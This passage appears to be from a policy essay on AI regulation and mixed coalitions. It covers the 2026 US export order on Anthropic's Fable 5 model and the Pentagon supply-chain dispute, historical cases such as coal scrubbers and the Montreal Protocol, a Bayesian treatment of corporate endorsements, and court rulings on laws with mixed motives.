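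A US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to take its best product off the market, which suggests that the state and a leading AI company do not share one interest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter on 12 June requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily comply without checking every user's nationality, and it shut off both models for everyone that night.

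Anthropic said that the government feared a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The case was the first known American use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

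The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Export law covers the *release* of technology, but a customer who only asks the model questions never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that someone who asks enough questions can copy the model by distillation, a danger Anthropic had often described. But the regulations don't treat giving a finished computer program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

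The department later allowed release to selected partners and ended the order on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. A company called Legion Legaltech had challenged the order in court a week earlier, but the department's reasons for withdrawing it remain unclear.

Anthropic lost sales and some of its reputation as a reliable supplier, though Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. American customers lost access because of a rule aimed at foreigners. For 18 days, OpenAI and Google faced no competition from Anthropic's best models, but there is no sign that either asked for the order. The Commerce Department gained the most lasting advantage, a precedent for deciding who may use a model. According to Kahn, the British government began to study what losing American models would cost its economy, partly because of the order.

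The episode is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic controls the agencies that restrict AI. A company that asks the government to regulate AI cannot be sure how officials will use that power. The episode does not show that Anthropic opposes such restrictions in principle. In its response, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

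### Anthropic against the Defense Department

A longer conflict had begun in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and had loosened its usual terms for national-security work, but it still prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

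According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, using powers the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

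In court, the government's lawyer said the department no longer trusted Anthropic and saw a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since an army cannot depend on software whose maker might add restrictions during a war. Many people would also rather have elected governments than companies decide how to defend a country. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying. The designation went further and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

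Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation. She found that the department had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).
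- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of "what Anthropic does, not why" it does it. In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate and deceptive sabotage.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the second ruling could turn ordinary contract terms into security risks. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law, but the dissent makes much the same point. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Until the court rules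 otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were already preparing in September to move all classified work to other suppliers by October.

In this conflict, Anthropic wanted a safety limit and the security agency wanted to remove it. The contract was worth only about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue as of August, so the company could afford to refuse the new terms, but the designation threatened much more of its business. Anthropic's rivals stood to gain the work it lost. A theory that treats Anthropic and the state as a single actor cannot explain this conflict, or why Anthropic found allies in Congress on chip exports while the White House supported Nvidia. An analyst has to ask which agency wants a rule and what that agency would gain from it.

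### When security becomes an argument against rules

Security arguments can support deregulation as easily as control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. OpenAI and Google both cited international competition when they advised the White House in 2025, as other opponents of regulation have done.

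Abiri, a law professor, argues that the belief rests on three assumptions, and rejects them all:

1. **A country can keep the lead it gains.** The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead bought with weaker rules may not last.
2. **Safety rules slow innovation substantially.** Abiri answers that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and compares them to environmental standards for cars.
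3. **Moving faster makes a country safer.** Weaker rules leave it more exposed to cyberattacks now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

The third argument is the strongest, because a country can suffer a disaster from its own models whether or not it is ahead. The strength of the second depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan places very little burden on a frontier developer, but a broad rule like the GDPR can discourage new products. The first argument creates a problem for supporters of regulation, because if abilities spread within months, a strict American law will not keep a dangerous ability out of foreign hands for long. Even a lead of a few months could also matter if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

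Only security agencies can assess certain dangers of AI, which is a reason not to exclude them from AI policy altogether, as some people would. To find out whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a company needs experts who know how the weapons work, and most of that knowledge is secret. This is why Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, to test its models. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign groups are trying to misuse AI.

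That is a good reason to let the agencies test models, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone how to respond to the results. An agency that cannot publish its evidence could still show it to a judge or to congressional committees with security clearance. It could also explain the problem to the developer, which Anthropic says the government did not do in enough detail in June.

### Separating security reasons from commercial ones

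**Does the rule bind domestic firms?** A rule that restricts only foreign companies protects domestic ones from competition, whatever else it does. Chip controls partly bind domestic firms, since they reduce Nvidia's sales, but they impose no duties on American laboratories that buy the same chips. If officials believe that enormous computing power is dangerous in itself, we would expect them to want safety duties for American users too. The Fable 5 order and the supply-chain designation each bound only one domestic firm. When a rule names a single company, officials should explain why its competitors' similar products are safe.

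**Does the rule depend on dangerous capability or on nationality?** Nationality is a sensible basis for a rule when the danger is a foreign army, so using it does not count against the Blackwell ban, which also depends on a chip's power. It was a poor basis for the Fable 5 order, because if a jailbreak could turn the model into a hacking tool, an American criminal could use it as well as a foreign one, and a hospital in London was no more dangerous than one in Boston. The GAIN AI Act did worse on this test than the Blackwell ban, because a Chinese company's access to a chip would have depended partly on how many Americans were waiting for one.

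**Do officials trade a control away in commercial bargaining?** If selling a chip to China endangers the United States, paying the government 15% or 25% of the price does not remove the danger. The officials who made these deals may have thought the danger small, as Sacks's argument about dependence implies, but then security was a weak reason for restricting those chips. A bargain is easier to defend if it exchanges one security benefit for another, such as giving up a chip control in return for minerals that the army needs.

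The supply-chain designation is harder to judge by this last test. Hegseth would presumably not have made it if Anthropic had signed the new contract terms. Signing a contract would not make a saboteur any safer, so the designation makes little sense as protection against sabotage. It makes more sense if the risk was Anthropic's power to enforce its restrictions, as the appeals court read it, because signing would have removed that power. But in that case the department was using a security law to win a dispute over purchase terms.

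## How rules backed by mixed coalitions have turned out in other industries

AI safety laws are too new to have much of a record, but rules on coal, timber, refrigerants and food have had decades to succeed or fail. Individual cases are useful evidence on whether rules with mixed backing turn out badly, but poor evidence on how often such backing gets a rule passed, because economists usually chose cases that had a coalition.

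### Scrubbers on new coal plants

Yandle thought the rule on power-plant scrubbers deserved the bootlegger-Baptist award for the 1970s. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain and lung disease, from a plant's exhaust. Under a 1971 standard, new plants could emit up to 1.2 pounds of the gas per million British thermal units of heat, and most utilities met the limit by burning low-sulphur coal, much of it from the West. This worried mining companies in the Midwest and East, whose coal often contains more sulphur. In 1977 Congress changed the law so that new plants also had to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant that even plants burning low-sulphur coal needed scrubbers.

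Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School attributed the change to a "clean air/dirty coal coalition". According to Regulation's *The Clean Air Act*, a 1981 summary of their article, environmental groups wanted scrubbers everywhere to protect the West's clean air, while eastern coal producers wanted to stop utilities from switching to western coal. The United Mine Workers lobbied alongside the National Clean Air Coalition. They settled for vague wording in the law and a committee report full of calls to protect eastern coal, rather than asking Congress to vote openly on compulsory scrubbers.

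Ackerman and Hassler predicted dirtier air in some populous areas, because a Midwestern utility that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for clean coal. Smith and Randle, in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), replied that this forecast used a version of the rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed in 1978. The version adopted in 1979 let plants burning low-sulphur coal remove less of the sulphur dioxide, using a cheaper type of scrubber. Forecasts made for the EPA put 1995 emissions 14% lower nationally, and 3% lower in the Midwest, than the 1971 standard would have allowed. The Midwestern forecast depended on the new scrubbers staying cheap. Smith worked for the EPA and Randle used to, but a federal appeals court also upheld the rule in full.

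The objection about cost is stronger. In a study for the Congressional Budget Office, *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market*, Thomasian (1982) estimated that the rule would cost $2,411 for each ton of sulphur dioxide removed beyond the 1971 standard. Letting new plants trade reductions with old ones would have achieved the same total for $550 a ton. Two other options, which excused the plants with the lowest emissions from scrubbing, would have cost $1,929 and $3,400 a ton. The large saving would therefore have come from including old plants, which produced about 80% of the emissions, and not just from letting new ones burn clean coal.

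Congress had already exempted old plants from the national standards in 1970, before this coalition formed. But costly scrubbers on new plants gave utilities another reason to keep old ones running. NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, about a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, puts the estimated death toll from the old plants' emissions in the hundreds of thousands. In 1990 Congress created a trading system that covered the old plants.

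The coal producers gained little. Thomasian forecast that utilities in the East and Midwest would buy 127 million tons of western coal in 2000 under the scrubber rule and 151 million under the old standard, a difference of just over 1% of forecast national production. Western coal was cheaper to mine, and its growth would have continued under any version of the rule.

### Owls, ethanol and tyre-pressure warnings

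In Yandle's next example, a company clearly profited, but it is less clear that it was part of a coalition. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers, to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the loss of federal timber raised the price of the timber it cut elsewhere. It earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81% more than a year earlier. Yandle noted that the company also employed biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland.

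Weyerhaeuser gained from the logging limits protecting the spotted owl because they raised its competitors' costs by cutting off their supply of federal timber. But environmental groups won the limits largely by suing under existing laws, before judges who did not need campaign money. Yandle does not show that the limits would have failed without Weyerhaeuser. We also can't judge from the company's profit whether the limits were worth having. The spotted owl has continued to decline, partly because the larger barred owl has moved into its territory, but the limits preserved old forest that spotted owls and other species need.

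Ethanol is much closer to the covert form, in which a business makes the moral argument itself. In the late 1990s, members of Congress from oil-producing areas were trying to end a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for fuel containing ethanol made from corn. Governments had just agreed on the Kyoto climate protocol, and the National Corn Growers Association began promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming. The agriculture secretary and a senior EPA official took up the argument, and the subsidy survived. Congress had created the subsidy in the 1970s, so the climate argument can explain only its survival. The climate benefit was doubtful because farmers and distillers burn a lot of fossil fuel to make ethanol, and the subsidy was the same for every gallon however much they burned.

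In another case, the product was more closely connected to the goal. A US law of 2000 required new cars to have a dashboard light that warns of a soft tyre. Boudreaux and Meiners summarise Sean Mulholland's research on the rule. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had wanted such warnings for decades, and the devices' manufacturers could sell many more once they were compulsory. Mulholland puts the cost at billions of dollars a year and thinks the effect on safety may even be negative. A later government survey found badly underinflated tyres about half as often on cars with the devices as on cars without them. That answers part of his objection, but it doesn't show how many accidents the devices prevented.

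### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In the best-known favourable case, a company profited from a rule that worked. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont made more of them than anyone else, and it came to support the treaty late:

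- **1974 to 1978.** Chemists warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. DuPont opposed restrictions but promised to stop production if the evidence became convincing. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in non-essential spray cans, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University programme.
- **1984 to 1985.** British scientists detected the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation that set no limits.
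- **1986 to 1987.** DuPont announced its support for an international limit. A year later governments agreed the protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.
- **1988.** In early March DuPont still saw no need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", as *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes it. Later that month a scientific panel reported worse ozone loss than expected, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

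*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's support for international regulation of CFCs to its economic interests, the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising alternatives, but customers had little reason to pay more for them while cheap CFCs remained legal. An international rule suited DuPont better than a purely American one, which would have let its foreign competitors keep selling CFCs.

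Greenpeace drew the same conclusion about motive and objected that DuPont planned to dominate the market for replacements. The charge is plausible, but the treaty worked anyway. Governments later tightened it into a complete phase-out, and every country ratified it. According to the UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. The agency expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The small hole of 2025 is weaker evidence than the chemical measurements because, as Steinbrecht (2026) notes, ozone varies a lot from year to year.

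Many companies switched to profitable replacements called hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but do trap heat. A 2016 amendment to the treaty reduces their use. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified it and that it should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. DuPont's commercial interest helped protect the ozone layer but gave the company no reason to avoid replacements that warm the climate.

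The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, a pesticide. Californian strawberry growers said they had no affordable substitute, and the US government kept requesting exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. The treaty and the scientific institutions were the same, but the growers expected to lose money from the change.

### The American food laws of 1906

In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which banned adulterated and mislabelled products. It also passed a law on meat inspection. In the familiar account, Congress acted to protect the public after journalists and reformers exposed revolting practices, above all in Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*.

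Jack High and Clayton Coppin emphasise commercial and bureaucratic interests in *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry* (1988). Distillers of straight whiskey, which they aged in barrels, were losing business to "rectifiers", who mixed whiskey with cheap neutral spirit. Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, campaigned for the food law and considered the rectifiers' product an imitation. If the law made rectifiers label it as one, the distillers would gain customers and Wiley's bureau would gain power.

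*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) used legislative history and statistical analysis to study the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. It concluded that producers seeking an advantage, reformers worried about quality, and the press and its allies in government all contributed to the law. It also found that the groups behind the law did not benefit in the end, because they could not control the agency or the courts that enforced it. For example, the government at first sided with the distillers of straight whiskey, but in 1909 President Taft ruled that blends could also be sold as whiskey if the label said what they were.

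The whiskey dispute also concerns only a small part of the law. Makers of patent medicines had to state on the label if their products contained alcohol, opium or cocaine. That information was useful to a parent buying cough syrup, regardless of what the distillers wanted. The meat law is open to a similar dispute. Large meatpackers wanted a federal stamp to reassure foreign buyers, and they persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for inspection. The law therefore subsidized the meatpackers while also providing the public with inspected meat.

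### Coalitions that carry a rule abroad

Some political scientists treat mixed coalitions as an ordinary way to spread environmental protection. In *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), Elizabeth DeSombre asked why the United States pressed other countries to adopt some of its rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries but not others. She found that the government was most likely to act when environmentalists wanted wider protection and an American industry, already bound by the rule at home, wanted its foreign competitors bound too.

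In the late 1980s the United States required shrimpers to fit their nets with a trapdoor through which sea turtles could escape. Shrimpers resisted, and some blockaded Texas ports in 1989. But once they had to use the devices, they had a reason to support a law passed that year that banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection for turtles. Environmentalists wanted the law to protect the turtles, and several Latin American countries adopted the devices. Nests of the Kemp's ridley turtle increased from about 700 in 1985 to about 20,000 in 2009, although guards on the nesting beaches also contributed to the increase.

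Even when a coalition got the United States to threaten another country, the threat could fail. DeSombre found that success depended on whether the target country needed the American market and believed the United States would carry out the threat. Industry support made the threat more believable, since a government is more likely to block imports when its own producers would welcome it. Whaling fits this account. In the 1980s Japan agreed to stop commercial whaling after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. But American fishermen wanted those waters for themselves, and the government soon ended Japan's access anyway. The United States then had much less to threaten Japan with, and Japan continued whaling under a scientific exemption.

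David Vogel found in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can strengthen countries' rules, although many people feared it would weaken them. Carmakers that had already built cleaner cars to sell in California lost little if other places adopted California's standards. In the 1980s, German manufacturers that sold cars in America accepted strict European emissions limits more readily than French and Italian makers of small cars.

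Vogel also described coalitions that used environmental rules against imports. Denmark required brewers to sell beer in refillable bottles of approved types, which was easy for Danish brewers but expensive for foreign ones that had to ship the empties home. In 1988 the European Court of Justice upheld the deposit-and-return system but struck down a limit on sales in unapproved bottles. The court could keep the environmental benefit while removing much of the protection from competition because the two came from different clauses.

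### How often mixed backing makes the difference

Yandle's examples are nearly all rules that passed or survived, so they can't show that a rule needs support from both moral advocates and businesses. Suppose a legislature considers 200 bills. Both groups back 160 of them, only one group backs the other 40, and half the bills in each set pass. Of the 100 new laws, 80 will have mixed backing. Someone who studied only those laws might think mixed backing helped them pass, even though bills with one group's backing passed at the same rate.

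Examples of proposals that failed despite mixed backing are easy to find. Environmentalists and companies that expected to profit, including a renewable-energy division of Enron, supported the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it. The GAIN AI Act and SB 1047 also failed with some support from both kinds of backers. Nobody seems to have counted such cases properly across many kinds of regulation, so the share of rules that pass because of mixed backing is unknown.

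Horpedahl's *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* (University of Central Arkansas, 2020) counted at least 21 attempts since 1993 to legalise alcohol sales across an Arkansas county. Ten reached the ballot, and all ten won. The count does not establish what stopped the other 11, because a petition can fail through poor organisation as well as opposition from liquor stores.

Horpedahl's article for the Cato Institute suggests a better comparison. Some dry counties have only dry neighbours, so no liquor store is close enough to lose much from legalisation. Comparing petitions in these counties with petitions elsewhere would be a fairer test of whether the stores' money matters, because stores may choose to fight only where they expect to win but can't choose where county lines are. The researcher would need to allow for differences in religion, and the churches' contribution would still be hard to isolate.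 In Faulkner County in 2014, for example, liquor stores spent $280,000 against legalisation and the local newspaper interviewed the president of a Baptist college, but the petition might have failed even without him.

In *Why are there so few breweries in the south?* (2016), the economist Stephan Gohmann compared the number of breweries in different states with campaign contributions from big brewers, the number of beer distributors per person and the share of Southern Baptists. In the South, higher values of all three were associated with fewer breweries. Elsewhere the associations were insignificant or positive. This difference would be expected if brewers' contributions were effective only where there was also religious opposition to alcohol. But the South differs from other regions in many ways, and states with more Baptists might simply have fewer beer drinkers. A sharper test would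 be whether the same contribution has a larger effect in a more Baptist state with similar demand for beer.

### What separated the better rules from the worse

The cases differ most in how closely the profit depended on achieving the goal.

| Rule | How the business profited | Connection to the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers | Utilities had less reason to abandon high-sulphur coal | Weak | Forecasts of lower emissions, at a high cost |
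| Owl protection | Less federal timber reached the market | Strong | Forest preserved, but owls still declining |
| Ethanol subsidy | Payment for every gallon | Weak | Doubtful climate benefit |
| Montreal Protocol | Customers had to replace CFCs | Strong | Ozone-depleting chemicals falling |
| Shrimp import law | Foreign competitors had to protect turtles too | Strong | More turtle nests, partly for other reasons |

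Although the logging limits were closely connected to the owl's survival, they were not enough to protect it, because logging was only one of the threats it faced. The ozone treaty also had the advantage that industry could supply substitutes and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air without relying on the companies. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

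For AI, the connection between profit and safety depends on the rule. Mandatory evaluation brings evaluators income, and it can also make models safer if evaluators are free to fail a client. A ban on all open-weight models would be more like the scrubber rule, because companies that sell closed models would profit even if a banned model was harmless. Federal preemption that places only weak duties on AI companies would be closer to the ethanol subsidy, because the companies would benefit whether or not the public became safer.

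Risky AI models have only partial substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but the general abilities that make an AI model useful to a programmer can also make it useful to a hacker. The closest substitute is an equally capable model with better safeguards. A developer that had one would have the same reason DuPont had to want strict rules, and its support could be useful if the safeguards worked.

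Measurement is the weakest point of AI safety rules. Officials can count computing power, reported incidents and the dangerous requests that a model refuses in a test, but none of these counts shows how much the risk of a catastrophe has fallen. Testers also need access that developers control. When results are hard to measure, legislators are tempted to require a particular procedure instead, as they did with scrubbers, and the companies that already use it gain an advantage. Where a result can be measured, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, a rule could set a target and let each developer decide how to meet it.

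Exempting existing products would probably do less harm in AI than it did with coal, because companies replace their best models within months, while power plants run for decades. Open-weight models are an exception, since people can keep using their copies indefinitely. Open-weight models would also weaken the trade pressure that DeSombre describes, because the United States can block shrimp imports, but a foreign developer that gives its model away has no American sales to lose.

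## Deciding whether a coalition's motives count against its rule

Mixed coalitions have produced both good and bad rules, so a company's profit from an AI safety law doesn't show whether the law is worth having, though it might be a reason for suspicion. Critics of the leading AI companies often treat the profit as strong evidence against the law. Defenders of these laws reply that hardly any law passes without support from someone who profits from it.

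### The case that profit discredits a rule

Legislators know less about AI than the companies they regulate, and a company can mislead them without lying. Suppose a developer pays for ten studies of a licensing system. Four find a safety benefit and six find none, but the developer's lobbyists show a legislator only the four. The studies were all done honestly, but she will think the case for licensing is much stronger than it is. If a safety charity then repeats the four results in good faith, she may mistake this for independent confirmation, although the charity is relying on the same studies.

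Profit can also affect the details of the rule. Several versions of a safety law might reduce risk equally well, and a company will push for the one that costs its rivals most. Advocates may accept that version because it achieves their main goal. The public is then better off than with no law, but worse off than it would have been with another version.

The third objection is that a coalition's motives can undermine trust in its rule. Long after a safety rule passes, it depends on engineers to report incidents and voters to resist repeal. People who think the rule is a racket have less reason to cooperate, and they may distrust the next safety law too. Some supporters of OpenAI's child-safety measure in California reportedly felt misled when they learned who was paying for the campaign, whatever they thought of the measure's text.

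This last objection is the easiest to abuse. An accusation of capture can destroy trust even if it is false, so if lost trust were enough to reject a rule, opponents could defeat any rule by accusing its supporters. The other two objections give an analyst something to check, namely the missing studies and the alternative wording.

### The case that every law has beneficiaries

Fire codes make money for sprinkler companies, and seat-belt laws make money for companies that sell seat belts. Leaving an industry unregulated also benefits someone, usually the companies that would have paid to comply. If every option benefits someone, knowing that an option has beneficiaries cannot help anyone choose between them.

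Refusing to pass any law that a company profits from would also favour a bill's opponents. Its supporters would have to show that nobody on their side stood to gain from it, while opponents could spend as much as they liked to protect their own interests.

Salib faulted complaints about vague wording because they would apply to any law, and the objection that a company will profit has the same fault. He thinks the average AI bill is "technologically illiterate" and infeasible, so a legislature that rejects a fairly good one will probably end up with something worse or nothing. He adds that Congress could still override bad state laws if they multiplied later.

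Salib's argument is weaker if a flawed law is hard to repair. Yandle's theory predicts that it will be, because both sides of the coalition will defend it. A legislator should therefore compare a bill with what is likely to happen if it doesn't pass, and also ask who would resist correcting it once it is law.

Every law benefits someone, so the mere existence of a beneficiary is almost no help in judging a law. The size and source of the benefit can be much more informative, because laws differ in how much their beneficiaries profit and, as with the ozone treaty and the scrubber rule, in whether that profit depends on achieving the law's goal.

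### A rule's merit and the evidence for it

The merit of a rule depends on what it would do, compared with the alternatives. The same text, enforced in the same way by the same agency, would have the same effects whoever proposed it. Rejecting a rule because its proposer would profit from it is a fallacy called circumstantial *ad hominem*. Accepting a rule because its supporters are sincere is equally fallacious, as is dismissing Andreessen's arguments against regulation because he invests in AI.

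Most people cannot check for themselves whether an evaluation would catch a dangerous model. They have to rely on what others tell them, so the interests of those others are relevant. Similarly, lawyers may ask an expert witness who is paying her, and the answer can reasonably affect how much a jury believes her.

A company's motives are a reason to discount the claims it asks people to take on trust. If Anthropic publishes a test that other researchers can repeat, they can judge the result without knowing why Anthropic published it. They should still ask whether it ran other tests and withheld the results.

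### How much an endorsement should count

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how large the discount should be. Call a rule good if it is better than what would happen without it. Then:

odds that the rule is good, after an endorsement = odds before × (chance that the company would endorse a good rule ÷ chance that it would endorse a bad one)

Suppose someone starts by thinking a rule is as likely to be good as bad, a prior of 50%. The table shows what she should think after each of three companies endorses it or declines to. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real companies.

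| Company | Would endorse a good rule | Would endorse a bad rule | Chance the rule is good if it endorses | Chance if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from almost any rule | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Loses by the rule | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Prefers bad rules | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |

An example with 100 good rules and 100 bad ones shows where the first result comes from. The company endorses 90 of the good rules and 80 of the bad ones, so 90 of its 170 endorsements, or 53%, go to good rules. This company resembles Yandle's bootlegger, an incumbent that would profit from almost any costly rule because its rivals would suffer more. Its support is almost no evidence that a rule is good. Its refusal to support a rule is stronger evidence because it refuses so rarely.

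The second company could be a leading developer considering a rule that slows the leaders and lets challengers catch up. It has a commercial reason to oppose the rule, so its support suggests it has seen a real danger. The third could be a developer that wants a weak federal law to override stricter state laws. That law would be bad in the sense used here, because the public would be safer without it. The company's enthusiasm should make people more doubtful of the law.

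It can be hard to tell whether a company that endorses a rule would lose by it or secretly gain, like the first company in the table. If an observer thinks the two equally likely, the endorsement raises the chance that the rule is good to only about 60%, far below 89%. The arguments over whether Anthropic would lose anything by its own proposals therefore matter a great deal.

Adding more companies may not help either. If five companies like the first each reached its view independently, their joint endorsement would raise the chance to 64%, but if they were all following the same commercial interest, it would stay at 53%. Dozens of corporate signatures on a letter can therefore provide little more evidence than one.

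The same discount applies to opponents. If an investor would oppose 90% of bad rules and 80% of good ones, their opposition to a rule should lower the estimated chance that it is good from 50% to 47%.

None of this outweighs strong independent evidence. If good research had already raised the chance that a rule is good to 80%, an endorsement from the company that prefers bad rules would lower it to 67%, and the rule would still deserve support. In practice, these percentages are guesses, but a company's record on earlier bills can improve them. A company that has endorsed every bill, or opposed every bill, gives us little information by doing so again.

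### How courts treat mixed purposes

In 1977 Minnesota banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic containers but allowed throwaway paperboard cartons. The legislature said it wanted to save energy and reduce waste. The law also favoured a local industry, since Minnesota produced a lot of the pulpwood used in cartons, while all the plastic resin came from companies elsewhere. A trial judge found that the law's "actual basis" was to help parts of the state's dairy and pulpwood industries.

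In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. It accepted that conservation was the real purpose, and it would not strike down a law merely because some legislators had sought votes by mentioning its "beneficial side effects on state industry". Opponents had produced impressive evidence that cartons were worse for the environment than plastic, but the court held that the question was "at least debatable" and that judges should leave such questions to legislators.

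The court also considered whether the law unfairly burdened trade between states. It noted that several of the companies suing were from Minnesota, and called the presence of losers inside the state a "powerful safeguard against legislative abuse". Likewise, an AI rule that costs Nvidia or Meta money will face well-funded opponents in Washington, but one that burdens companies that don't exist yet may face none. Justice Powell disagreed with this part of the decision. He thought his colleagues had no basis for setting aside the trial judge's findings about motive, and wanted Minnesota's highest court to consider the trade question first.

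Two federal appeals courts later reached opposite conclusions about nearly identical laws in Tennessee and Oklahoma, which allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. Tennessee required two years of training, while Oklahoma required 60 college credits and an apprenticeship in which the applicant embalmed 25 bodies. About 5% or less of the training concerned caskets.

The Sixth Circuit's *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002) struck down Tennessee's law after examining the state's reasons for it:

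- **Public health.** The state said that a leaking casket could spread disease. But it allowed families to use a homemade casket, or none at all.
- **Protection from fraud.** The state could have applied its rules on honest selling directly to casket shops, without making shopkeepers train as funeral directors.
- **Care for the bereaved.** The state said that funeral directors learn how to treat grieving people. But families who bought a casket elsewhere still needed a funeral director, and the state demanded no such training from the caterers at a wake.

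The only remaining rationale was protecting funeral directors, who typically marked up caskets by 250% to 600%. The court held that shielding a group of businesses from competition is not a legitimate purpose.

In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's law. It held that a state may protect a local industry as an end in itself unless a federal law or a specific part of the Constitution forbids it, and that the legislature's actual motives are irrelevant. Otherwise, the court warned, the licensing of doctors, plumbers and many others would be open to legal challenge. Judge Tymkovich agreed with the result but thought a law must offer some public benefit besides protecting an industry. He found one in the licensing board's action against funeral directors who had mistreated customers.

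The Fifth Circuit sided with the Sixth in 2013, in a case about monks who made wooden caskets, according to Reason. In *Sensational Smiles, LLC v. Mullen* (2015), the Second Circuit sided with the Tenth and upheld a Connecticut rule that only dentists could shine an LED lamp into a customer's mouth to whiten teeth. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court declines to answer important economic liberty question* reports that the Supreme Court would not hear the Connecticut case, leaving the conflict unresolved. The foundation opposes laws of this kind and had argued against Oklahoma's.

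The Sixth Circuit's method is more useful for judging an AI bill. The Tenth Circuit's main reasons for ignoring motives concern the proper role of judges, who should not overrule elected legislators whenever they disagree with them. Those reasons don't apply to legislators or voters. The Tenth Circuit also accepted that Oklahoma's law might impose a "needless, wasteful requirement" and told the casket sellers to seek help from voters, although a bill to help such sellers had already failed in committee three times.

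### Inferring protection from a rule's design

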